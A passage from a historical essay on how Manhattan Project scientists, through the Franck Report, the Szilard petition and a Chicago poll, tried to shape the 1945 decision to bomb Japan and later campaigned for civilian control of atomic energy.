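Byrnes already had a formal role in the decision. In early May, Stimson had set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy, and Byrnes sat on it as Truman's personal representative. The other members were Bush, Conant, Karl Compton (Arthur's brother and the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology), William Clayton of the State Department, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, and Stimson's assistant George Harrison. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised the committee as its Scientific Panel. Scientists and engineers were well represented, but none had joined to argue against using the bomb on a city.

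The committee's official task, as the Nuclear Museum quotes it, covered wartime controls, publicity, postwar research and legislation. It did not mention how to use the bomb, but the members discussed that anyway on 31 May. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade the Japanese to surrender. This meant exploding a bomb before observers at an uninhabited place instead of using it first on a city. The others objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would waste the shock of a new weapon.

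The committee wanted the greatest possible psychological effect. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, reports that its preferred target was an important war factory with many workers, closely surrounded by their houses. Bernstein reads this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, because the houses would contain women and children. On 1 June, after the committee met executives from the companies that ran the project's plants, Byrnes proposed that it advise using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, and the others agreed. They also advised giving no warning. Stimson took the advice to Truman on 6 June, although Byers reports that historians believe Byrnes had already obtained Truman's decision in person on 1 June.

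Groves had written in an April report for Truman that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Burr describes how historians disagree about how much was left to decide. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made a real choice between different forms of diplomacy and warfare, while Bernstein thinks he never questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb. The committee dismissed the main alternative in one conversation, which fits Bernstein's view better. Anyone who wanted to stop the bombing therefore had to persuade officials to reconsider a question they regarded as largely settled.

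On his way home from Spartanburg, Szilard stopped in Washington to see Oppenheimer, who was there for the committee's upcoming meeting, and told him that bombing Japanese cities would be a serious mistake. Oppenheimer said that the bomb would make a very big bang but was of no use in war. He wanted to tell the Russians about it beforehand, though, and asked whether they wouldn't then understand its use on Japan. Szilard answered that they would "understand it only too well".

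### The argument of the Franck Report

The Army was furious about the visit to Byrnes, and Groves told Bartky that giving Byrnes a secret document had been a grave breach of security. According to Szilard, Compton tried to calm things down by appointing a committee under Franck to study whether and how to use the bomb. The Department of Energy describes the committee as a "second opinion", formed after Compton briefed the Met Lab about the Interim Committee on 2 June. Both accounts may be true.

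Byers believes that Compton did not tell his staff that the Interim Committee would advise immediate use of the bomb, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says that he reported the committee's conclusions. The text that Franck's group produced on 11 June supports Byers, because the group welcomed the new committee and wrote as though nobody had yet advised the President. Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born chemist, drafted the text and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan. The group also included Glenn Seaborg, one of the discoverers of plutonium.

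*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began by arguing that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. Secrecy would fail because, as Bohr had said, scientists abroad already knew the basic facts. The British knew nearly everything, the French could catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the possibilities in 1940. After the war, the project's staff would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems. Controlling uranium ore would fail too. Friendly countries held the largest known deposits, but Russia covered a fifth of the world's land and already mined radium, so the chance that it had no large reserves was too small to rely on.

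Staying ahead in numbers would not be enough either. An enemy with fewer bombs could hide them in American cities and set them off together, and its fear of being outnumbered would be a reason to strike first. The United States was especially exposed because its industry and population were crowded into a few large cities. Franck's group thought that without an international agreement, the only real protection was to disperse both across the country. They admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult, and they seem to have included it mainly to show what the country would face without an agreement.

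Franck's group then considered how to reveal the bomb to the world, and tried to make an argument that did not depend on the reader's view of Russia. If an agreement was possible, it would need trust, which a surprise attack would destroy. Other nations would hardly believe that a country sincerely wanted to abolish such an indiscriminate weapon after preparing it in secret and suddenly using it. The report therefore proposed a demonstration in the desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. America could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use."

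If no agreement was possible, the Franck Report argued, the United States should reveal the bomb as late as possible, because revealing it would immediately start an arms race. The wartime plants had taken three years to build and depended on rare uranium-235 or on plutonium made with great effort. Franck's group expected a second stage, in which reactors would convert common uranium and thorium into fissile material and provide a substantial stockpile within five or six years. Until then, it was better to leave other countries unsure whether a bomb would work at all.

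The Franck Report thus gave readers reason to reject a surprise attack whether they expected Soviet cooperation or ruled it out. A demonstration made sense only if they expected cooperation. If they ruled it out, the United States was to show nothing. Later summaries, including the Department of Energy's, tend to leave this out and present the report as a plea for a demonstration. The group also allowed for Byrnes's problem with Congress. It expected voters to understand that a country can prepare a weapon and not use it, as the United States had with poison gas, but accepted that waiting might be a mistake if funding would end without a demonstration.

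The case for delay was the weaker one because it relied on keeping rivals uncertain, and Soviet leaders had already learned more from their spies than the group supposed. The group also never estimated how many lives a quicker end to the war would save. It said only that later benefits "may" outweigh those lives, which was a reason to decide carefully but didn't show what the decision should be.

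The Franck Report was more specific about international control than Bohr's memorandum for Roosevelt had been. Inspectors living at the mines could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to separate uranium-235 on a large scale, though this would also rule out nuclear power. Alternatively, countries could produce as much as they liked while an international body tracked every pound of uranium. To stop anyone from hoarding bomb material under the second scheme, the report passed on a suggestion to "denature" fissile material by mixing it with another isotope, in the hope of making it useless for bombs but still usable in reactors. Franck's group thought a country would need two or three years to develop a way of undoing this. Any attempt to obstruct the inspectors would count as renouncing the agreement.

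### How good were the forecasts?

Franck's group predicted that, once the United States had revealed the bomb, other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to catch up fully if the Americans kept working hard. The first estimate was close, even though the Soviet Union was a closed country and its programme was secret. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one four years and six weeks later, on 29 August 1949.

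The Chicago forecast was accurate partly by luck, because the forecasters considered only what Soviet physicists could do on their own and left out spying. Ord reports a common estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. By that estimate, without spying the Soviet test would have come about five or six years after the American one, and the forecast would have been slightly too short.

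Groves, who is usually credited with a forecast of up to twenty years, was further off. His confidence rested largely on controlling the supply of ore. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, explains that Groves tried hard to corner the world's uranium and thorium, and considered this even more important to an American monopoly than secrecy. By Ord's figures, the Americans and British controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, and a uranium shortage did slow the Soviet programme. But the Soviets found uranium in defeated Germany, which brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year, and low-grade ore was too common for anyone to control for long, as Szilard had told Byrnes in May.

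Officials already expected the monopoly to be short before the Franck Report, however. Most of those at the Interim Committee's meeting on 31 May conceded that it would be, and the industrialists they met the next day put the American lead in production plants at three to ten years. Bush and Conant had given Stimson an estimate of four years the previous autumn. The committee accepted much the same forecast as Franck's group but concluded that the United States should try to stay ahead in case international relations deteriorated.

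The Franck Report's forecast of the weapon was too cautious. It described a bomb that might exist "ten years hence", containing 20 kilograms of fissile material and exploding at 6 per cent efficiency, which means 1.2 kilograms would split. Each kilogram that splits releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT, so the explosion would equal roughly 20,000 tons and could destroy about three square miles of a city. By Ord's figures, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki two months later yielded about 21,000 tons, and the Hiroshima bomb about 13,000.

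This error weakened the group's military argument. Franck and his colleagues doubted that the first bombs, which they believed would be small and inefficient, could break Japan's will to fight, especially as ordinary bombing had already burned much of Tokyo, Osaka and Kobe. They worked in Chicago while others designed the bomb at Los Alamos, and compartmentalization may have kept the better estimates from them.

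### The reply from Washington

Franck took the report to Washington for Stimson on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the Secretary was out of town, and Franck left the report with an assistant. Rabinowitch later said that the scientists felt they were living behind "a kind of soundproof wall". They could write to Washington or go and talk to someone there, but they never got a reaction.

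Compton attached a note complaining that the group had not mentioned "the probable net saving of many lives", or that without use in this war the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in another. The first complaint was wrong, because the report twice weighed the saving of American lives against the later costs. Szilard had made the second argument to Bush in January 1944. Ord thinks that using the bomb in war could both show people how terrible it was and set a precedent for using it again, and he finds it unclear which effect was stronger.

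Byers believes that Compton meant his note to weaken the report's influence, since he assured Stimson in it that the Scientific Panel would consider the matter and reply within days. Burr describes the note more kindly, saying that Compton raised doubts but urged Stimson to study the report. Whatever he intended, Compton was in an awkward position, because he directed the laboratory that had produced the report, forwarded it with his objections, and then sat on the panel that judged its proposal.

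*Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) is the panel's two-page answer, dated 16 June. The panel members wrote that some of their fellow scientists wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others wanted the military use most likely to bring surrender. They felt closer to the second group. They could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also recommended telling Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, about the project before using the bomb, and inviting suggestions for cooperation. On this they agreed more with Bohr than with the leaders who had rejected his advice.

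The four men ended by denying that scientists had any "claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems of atomic power. But their advice on a demonstration depended on a political judgment. Physicists could say whether a bomb would explode on an island and what observers would see, but whether the sight would make Japan surrender was a question about Japanese politics, which by their own account they had no special ability to answer. Their answer still gave the Interim Committee a scientific reason to drop the idea. Franck's group had made a similar disclaimer, but argued that a few citizens who knew of a grave danger had a duty to speak about it.

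The panel also answered only half of the report's argument. It described the advocates of a demonstration as people who hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared for future negotiations, but it did not address the argument that, if negotiations were hopeless, revealing the bomb would start an arms race too early.

On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice to use the bomb as soon as possible on an urban and industrial target. It accepted part of the panel's first recommendation, advising Truman to tell Stalin about the weapon at the coming Allied conference at Potsdam, near Berlin. *Nuclear Time Capsule* (Vaynman, 2005) says that neither the committee nor the panel seriously considered the Franck Report's proposals for international control. The committee had discussed control separately, and Stimson had told Truman on 6 June that its members generally favoured open research and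 international inspection. But they treated control as a matter for after the war, while Franck's group thought that how the bomb was first used might decide whether control was possible at all.

It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report, but he did receive its main arguments. Burr's collection includes a memorandum of 26 June in which Harrison summarized them for him. Franck's group had therefore gained some access to Stimson, but it was secondhand and came too late, five days after the Interim Committee had confirmed its advice.

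The public read a censored version. When Rabinowitch asked to publish the report in 1946, Manhattan Project officials required eight changes, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine he had helped to found, printed the result that May. Some of the cuts protected technical information, such as the value of thorium, but others were plainly political. Wellerstein found that the censors removed a warning that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an agreement, and changed a remark that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone". In another sentence, the scientists feared that early, unannounced use might make other nations see the United States as "a nascent Germany". It was so heavily blacked out that Wellerstein could read it only in an original copy in the National Archives, and he is still unsure of one word.

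### Ralph Bard's dissent

One member of the Interim Committee, Bard, did change his mind. On 27 June he told Stimson in *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* (Bard, 1945) that Japan should have some warning, perhaps two or three days before the attack. ("S-1" was an official code name for the bomb.) His main stated reason was America's position as a humanitarian nation and its people's sense of fair play.

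Bard also thought that the Japanese government might be looking for an opportunity to surrender. He suggested that American emissaries meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the coast of China after the Potsdam conference. The Americans could explain Russia's position, give some information about the bomb, and offer whatever assurances Truman was willing to make about the Emperor. Bard doubted that anyone in the country could judge the chances of this working, and concluded, "The only way to find out is to try it out."

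Unlike Franck's group, Bard did not ask for a demonstration. He did not rule out bombing a city, but he combined the warning with terms that Japan might accept. Harrison forwarded the memorandum to Stimson the next day, and it changed nothing. Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard took his case to Truman in person, but Burr notes that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment logs support his denial. Bard was neither a refugee nor a junior scientist, and he had a seat on the committee, so being an outsider can't explain why his advice failed.

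### Would a demonstration have worked?

Two objections raised on 31 May were that the Japanese could move prisoners to the demonstration site or shoot down the plane. These were possible only if the Americans announced a drop over Japanese territory, and could not easily happen on a desert or island of America's choosing, as the Franck Report proposed eleven days later. The panel had a chance to work out such a demonstration in June, but in its reply it didn't offer a plan for one or explain why it would fail.

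There was good reason to fear a dud before the July test, and less after it. Stimson (1947) argued in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* that even a successful test on the ground could not prove that a bomb dropped from an aircraft would explode at the right height. But for a demonstration, the Americans could have set off a device on a tower, as they did in New Mexico, instead of dropping it from an aircraft, and invited observers only after a private test had succeeded. A failure in front of the Japanese would still have been embarrassing, and might have encouraged them to fight on.

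A more serious drawback was that a demonstration would use up a scarce bomb. In April, Groves expected one uranium bomb about 1 August and a plutonium bomb later that month, so a demonstration would have used a large part of the first month's supply. Ord estimates that by the end of the war the uranium plants were producing enough for one more bomb every two months, though the plutonium plants were more productive. Byers points out that the invasion of Japan was not due until 1 November, so there was time to try a demonstration. But the fighting and the ordinary bombing would have continued while the observers travelled and the Japanese government decided.

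The best evidence against a demonstration is what it took to make Japan surrender. Japan did not surrender in the three days between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the Japanese records in Burr's collection, the Emperor decided to accept the Allied terms at conferences on 9 and 14 August, after the Soviet Union had also declared war. Japan's leaders had been divided for months. The navy minister had secretly asked Admiral Sokichi Takagi to find a way to end the war, and the group of officials around Takagi had concluded that the Emperor would have to impose peace on the military and the government. A report from a few observers about an explosion on an island would probably not have been enough by itself.

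A demonstration combined with a promise to keep the Emperor, or with the Soviet declaration of war, might have had a better chance of bringing surrender. Historians disagree about whether even the promise would have helped. Alperovitz thinks American officials had good reason to believe that softer terms and Soviet entry would end the war without the bomb, while Herbert Bix thinks a clear statement about the Emperor would probably not have brought surrender. Szilard came to think the choice of target had distracted everyone from negotiation. In a 1960 interview quoted by Byers, he said a demonstration was not "the real issue", because forcing an end to the war by threatening violence was in a sense as immoral as using violence.

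The panel asked whether a demonstration would end the war, but Franck's group had proposed one mainly to make an agreement with other countries possible. The group allowed for using the bomb on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate the target area. Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, writes that the bombings might not have happened had Truman's administration heeded the report. That is true, but an administration that followed it fully could still have bombed a city, with more warning and with other governments sharing the responsibility.

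It is harder to judge whether a demonstration would have won Soviet trust. A demonstration would have spared the United States the charge of using the weapon without warning. But Stalin would still have watched a rival display a weapon he did not have, and Bohr had warned in March that an approach from a position of strength might look like coercion. The proposal depended on an American promise to give up the weapon and accept inspection along with everyone else. Nobody in Washington had agreed to make that promise, and the Interim Committee wanted to keep producing fissile material until an agreement existed.

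By the start of July, Szilard had concluded that the Interim Committee would judge the bomb by its immediate effects. The Franck Report had argued from American interests, but he now decided to oppose the bombing of cities on moral grounds in a petition to the President.

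## July and August 1945: The Szilard petition

Szilard did not expect his petition to stop the bombing. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalled thinking that the cards in the Interim Committee "were stacked" and that scientists could now only go on record against attacking Japanese cities. In the first days of July he wrote the petition, addressed to Truman, and sent it to every group leader at the Met Lab, asking each to let everyone in the group sign.

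Szilard (1945) explained his turn to moral arguments in a covering letter to colleagues, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*. He thought Truman would probably decide on grounds of expediency. But there were many such arguments on both sides, and weighing them required a thorough analysis of America's position after the war, which would not fit in a short petition. Szilard also reminded his colleagues that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their country's crimes. Those Germans would have risked their lives or liberty by protesting, while scientists on the project risked only their superiors' displeasure. And since the public did not know about the bomb, nobody else could object.

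A moral argument also suited a group that disagreed about strategy. On 19 July Szilard told Compton that some signers feared an arms race with Russia and wanted to keep the bomb hidden until the government had a policy. Others thought hiding it would make other countries distrustful, and wanted an early demonstration. Both groups could sign a petition that left the question out. Szilard drafted a separate letter to the Secretary of War about the arms race, but the copies in his papers are unsigned.

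### The draft and the final text

*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), the angrily worded draft of 3 July, called atomic bombs primarily a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities". It compared American air raids on Japan with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned a few years earlier. It ended by asking Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war".

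Fifty-nine people signed the draft, although Szilard later remembered about 53. He said the signers included all the leading physicists at the Met Lab and many of the leading biologists, but conspicuously few chemists. When he asked why, the chemists told him that the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. This reminded Szilard of Germans in the early 1930s who had decided that opposing the Nazis would do no good and would only lose them their influence. The comparison was unfair, because the chemists were asking how to save the most lives, which is also a moral question, and one that Szilard did not answer in his petition.

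Some colleagues offered to sign a milder version, so Szilard rewrote the text. The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked that the United States not use atomic bombs unless it had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked Truman to decide in the light of "all the other moral responsibilities which are involved". Szilard replaced the passages on ruthlessness with some of his earlier strategic argument, warning that if rival powers came to possess such weapons without any control, every country's cities would be in constant danger. He argued that America's lead gave it an "obligation of restraint", and that ignoring this would make it harder to bring the weapons under control later.

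Szilard and 69 others signed the final version. He gave the number as 67 at the time, and later accounts vary more widely, probably because the signatures were spread over nine copies.

Compton wrote in his memoirs that the petition's first draft had rejected any use of the bomb, and that other scientists had made Szilard approve its use after a suitable warning. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, shows that this is wrong. The draft already said there should be no atomic attack, "at least not unless" Japan had heard the terms and had a chance to surrender, and neither the draft nor the final version mentioned a warning about the bomb or a demonstration. But Kirstein goes too far in calling the two versions substantively the same. The draft included the condition about terms in its reasoning but not in its closing request, while the final version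 made it part of the order it asked Truman to give.

Rewriting the petition seems to have changed who signed it more than how many people did. About 20 of the 70 final signers were chemists. If Szilard was right that the chemists had not signed the original draft, several of its 59 signers must have declined to sign the milder version.

Most of the people who wrote the Franck Report did not sign either. Of the seven Kirstein lists, only Szilard and James Nickson, a physician, are among the petition's 70 signers. According to Szilard, Franck agreed with the petition but would sign only if it went to the President through official channels. Szilard feared that officials would hold it until the war was over, but he gave in. Franck's name is still missing, perhaps because the signature sheets had already gone round by then. Rabinowitch's reason is less clear. He later said in an NBC documentary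 that he had wanted to save the world by education and Szilard by conspiracy, which suggests that they disagreed about methods.

### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Wigner took a copy of the petition to Clinton Laboratories, the research site at Oak Ridge. On 13 July, 18 scientists there endorsed Szilard's draft but replaced its last paragraph with three conditions for using the bomb. Japan first had to have a chance to surrender on terms that allowed it to develop peacefully. It also had to receive convincing warnings that the United States would use a new weapon if it refused. Finally, America's allies had to share responsibility for using the bomb.

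A larger group at Oak Ridge signed a different statement, asking the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it "without restriction". In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest, one of the signers, later counted at least 67 names on the statement in the National Archives. So both Oak Ridge groups asked for the warning that Szilard had left out. More people might have signed, but military authorities stopped the circulation because the petition implied that a usable bomb existed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). The Army made the same complaint in Chicago, and Szilard wondered what it thought its scientists believed they had been building.

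Two Oak Ridge scientists, George Parker and D.S. Ballantine, wrote a counter-petition. They accused Szilard of endangering the project's security and claimed to speak for people with children "in the foxholes and warships of the Pacific". They expected later generations to regard the bomb as an ordinary weapon. Parker also wrote to Compton on 16 July that an impressive victory would help American diplomacy tame "the present hard-booted Russian ego". Byrnes had said something similar to Szilard in May, so the idea had support among both politicians and scientists. Ballantine soon had second thoughts. Kirstein notes that in September he signed a petition criticizing Groves for publicly dismissing the risk that other countries would get the bomb.

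Szilard's petition never circulated at Los Alamos. He had asked Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist there, to collect signatures, but Teller refused by letter. *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) dates the letter to 2 July, and the Atomic Archive dates it to 4 July. In the letter, *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945), Teller doubted that an agreement could outlaw any one weapon. He thought the only hope was to convince people that another war would be fatal, and for that "actual combat use might even be the best thing". He also thought scientists had no right to a say in how the bomb was used just because they happened to have invented it. He believed their duty was to get the secrecy lifted so that the public could decide. However, the public would not hear of the bomb until the government used it, so it could not decide whether that first use should happen.

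Teller later blamed Oppenheimer, who he said had persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. He told an interviewer he was ashamed of having listened. The letter suggests he needed little persuading. He sent Oppenheimer a copy with a note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views, at least on the main points. Some accounts say Oppenheimer banned the petition, but Gest concludes that he only talked Teller out of circulating it. Either way, the people who knew most about the bomb never got the chance to sign it.

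### The poll of the Chicago scientists

Compton wanted to know what the rest of the Met Lab thought, so he asked its director, Farrington Daniels, to hold a poll. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported that he gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to one group member at a time. Each voter put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. Daniels received 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in those sections.

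| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new opportunity to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then a new opportunity to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
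| 4. Withhold the bomb from military use, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels dated the vote "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's history blog, puts the vote before the first bomb test on 16 July. Thursday 12 July would fit both the weekday and the blog's account, and "18" could be a slip for "12". If so, the scientists voted before anyone knew that the bomb worked. Thursday 19 July is also possible if the blog is wrong.

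Both sides could claim the 46 per cent who chose the second option. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy at Oak Ridge, added them to the 15 per cent who chose the first and concluded that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960 *U.S. News and World Report* added them to the 26 per cent who chose the third and reported that 72 per cent had wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before the bomb was used in combat. Compton told Nichols that he too preferred the second option.

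The ballot did not define "military demonstration". As Kirstein points out, people used the phrase both for a limited attack on a military target with few civilian deaths and as a euphemism for bombing a city. In the second sense, Hiroshima was the demonstration, and Japan had three days to surrender before Nagasaki. But the ballot contrasted the demonstration with "full use", so most people who chose it probably expected something less than the destruction of a city.

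Few scientists in the poll held either extreme position. Only 15 per cent chose the option closest to the Interim Committee's advice, and only 13 per cent wanted to rule out military use in the war. The poll can't show how many agreed with Szilard's final petition, because none of the options mentioned publishing the surrender terms.

### How the petition failed to reach Truman

On 19 July Szilard gave Compton a signed copy of the petition and six unsigned ones, and asked him to forward the petition to the President through the War Department. The signed copy was in a separate envelope, which only people authorized to open the President's mail were to open. Truman had left for Europe on 6 July and was at Potsdam.

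Compton passed the papers to Nichols on 24 July, together with the poll results, and urged him to hurry. Nichols sent them to Groves the next day by military police courier. By Szilard's account, Nichols had promised that Groves would send the petition straight to Potsdam. Nichols did recommend forwarding the papers to the President "with the proper comments". Gest quotes him as reasoning that following the official route would make it easier to keep scientists with political ideas within it, and that the petitions and the poll together generally supported the plan to use the bomb.

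Groves kept the package for about a week and delivered it on 1 August to Stimson's office, where Harrison put it in the secret file. The museum says Stimson was still in Europe, but Kirstein says he had returned. Gest dates his return to 30 July, but contradicts himself elsewhere. Truman was crossing the Atlantic when the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, and he reached home the next day.

In a May 1946 memorandum, Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained the decision not to forward the petition. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the use of the bomb, that the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that the President was out of the country. The President's absence was a weak reason, since a courier could have taken the petition to Potsdam. The panel was also a poor substitute for the petition, because its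 four members had already advised against a demonstration and one of them, Compton, opposed Szilard's campaign.

But the petition might have achieved little even if Truman had read it. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if Japan refused. Japan did not accept. Truman could have replied that this met Szilard's first condition. Szilard could have objected that the terms were not detailed enough, since they did not settle the Emperor's future, but his petition had not mentioned the Emperor either. The 18 Oak Ridge scientists had set a stricter test, because they wanted Japan to know that the United States would use a new weapon, and the declaration did not mention one.

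In May, about five weeks before he drafted the petition, Szilard gave Byrnes his March memorandum for Roosevelt. Ord writes that the petition itself went through Byrnes, but the documents don't show this.

### Groves's case against Szilard

Groves was already looking for a way to act against Szilard. On 4 July, the date of Szilard's covering letter, Groves wrote to Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell, who had once employed Szilard at Oxford. He asked what Szilard had said when he met Cherwell in Washington in May 1943, and complained that Szilard had not shown "wholehearted cooperation in the maintenance of security". The letters are in Dannen's *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (1995). Dannen, who runs a website on Szilard, explains that Groves could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if Szilard had revealed secret information.

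Cherwell's answer of 12 July did not help Groves. Cherwell remembered that Szilard had worried about an arms race, and that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". When Cherwell raised a point arising from their work at Oxford, Szilard had refused to discuss it because he by then worked for the American government.

The museum places this search after the bombings, but the letters show that it began a month earlier. It is less certain that the petition caused the search. Groves had been angry with Szilard since the visit to Byrnes, and Mitchell writes in *The First Nuclear Protest* that the FBI was already following Szilard.

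After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition. He told the Manhattan Project's Chicago office that he considered the text declassified, notified the White House and sent a copy to the journal *Science*. But Groves wanted it reclassified as secret, and on 25 August Szilard had to telegraph the editors that he could not release it. When he asked why, an intelligence officer replied that readers might conclude that there had been dissension in the project, which might have slowed the work. Szilard remarked that the project's definition of "secret" covered anything that might hurt the prestige of a government activity. The petition stayed classified until the late 1950s, too late for its signers to use it in the arguments over postwar control.

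The documents do not support Ord's claim that the signers were fired. Officials compiled two lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. In a note to his transcription of the petition, Dannen says he thinks the lists were meant for retaliation. Kirstein sees them as a sign of continuing surveillance but found no evidence of a purge. Many people left the project after the war anyway, and Szilard stayed at the Met Lab until 1946. Signing may still have hurt some careers. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few signers kept working on weapons, because many could not get security clearance and others objected to the work.

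### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The physicist Joseph Rotblat had instead left Los Alamos in 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. Many scientists had joined because of the German threat, and Szilard's petition pointed out that this reason was gone at least seven months after Rotblat left. Teller also thought that someone with moral objections should leave. He told Szilard that if he came to share Szilard's objections, he should quit, and that he hardly thought he should start protesting.

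Rotblat could not make his departure a protest. According to Kirstein, officials threatened to arrest him if he discussed his views on the bomb, so he told colleagues he was returning to Europe to reunite his family. He took no part in completing the bomb, but his colleagues had no reason to follow him and the work continued. He also gave up any chance of arguing from inside the project in 1945. His reasons influenced others only later, when he could discuss them openly. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

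## August 1945 to August 1946: The scientists' public campaign and the law on civilian control

After Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Groves could no longer keep the atomic scientists from addressing the public. Instead of relying on Compton or a military courier to pass on their views, they could write to newspapers, testify to Congress and ask voters for help. On 12 August the government released Smyth's official account of the project, and scientists could openly discuss anything in it. Smyth wrote in the preface that citizens were ultimately responsible for national policy and needed information to carry out that responsibility. In the foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more without authorization would face severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

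For two months the scientists said little in public. They formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, but Szilard said that the War Department had asked them to show "the greatest possible reserve". *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) says that the order came from Groves and that laboratory leaders such as Oppenheimer and Compton probably passed it on. The scientists spoke out in October, when Truman urged Congress to pass an atomic energy bill quickly and they saw what was in it.

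### The May-Johnson bill

War Department lawyers had drafted the bill with the Interim Committee, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored it in Congress. The committee's July draft proposed a nine-member commission with a strong military presence and much the same powers as the Manhattan Project. The bill gave the commission sole custody of raw materials, plants, patents and technical information. A full-time administrator and a deputy would run it. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, civilians were meant to hold both posts, but the President could appoint military officers to them if he declared a security threat. Anyone who broke the security rules would risk a $100,000 fine and a prison sentence. The Department of Energy gives the maximum sentence as ten years, while the museum gives it as five.

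Bush and Conant, who had sat on the Interim Committee, testified for the bill alongside Groves. They argued that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. Lawrence and Fermi found the bill acceptable, and so did Oppenheimer, with some misgivings. Many scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge disagreed. They had put up with military control of research during the war but expected to exchange results freely again in peacetime. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, who had measured graphite with Fermi in 1940, warned that the bill's strict rules would keep young people out of the field.

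The Chicago and Oak Ridge associations also argued that the commission would be almost immune from criticism, because its own security rules could hide whatever critics might object to. Szilard had experienced this in August, when Groves used secrecy rules to stop him from publishing his petition. The Chicago group also recruited a law professor, Edward Levi. According to the Nuclear Museum, he objected that the bill would have the government judge how best to carry out research.

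May's committee held a single day of public hearings, on 9 October, and heard mostly from the bill's supporters. Szilard, Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Szilard and others went to Washington to meet members of Congress, and May agreed to a second day, on 18 October. That autumn, TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that the committee had received so many protests from scientists that it had begun to overhaul the bill. Some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

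### The Federation and the *Bulletin*

By the end of October, scientists from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. It had a small office and one secretary. Most of its members were young working scientists, and only six of the 23 delegates in Washington that November were 35 or older. Urey and Condon were among its best-known leaders. Drueding notes that Lawrence, Oppenheimer, Conant, Compton and Fermi, who already advised the government, stayed out of the movement. By 1948 the federation had nearly 2,500 members, according to its *Our History*.

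In December 1945 the Chicago group started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Its editor was Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report. The movement also published *One World or None*, a book of essays for the general public, with contributions from Einstein, Bohr, Szilard and Oppenheimer, among others. Oppenheimer wrote for the scientists' cause but did not join their organization.

Most Americans had never seen scientists campaign, and they listened partly because this was new and partly because the scientists had helped build the bomb. The scientists also found allies with far more members than they had, including the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions. These groups were harder for a senator to dismiss than a few hundred physicists.

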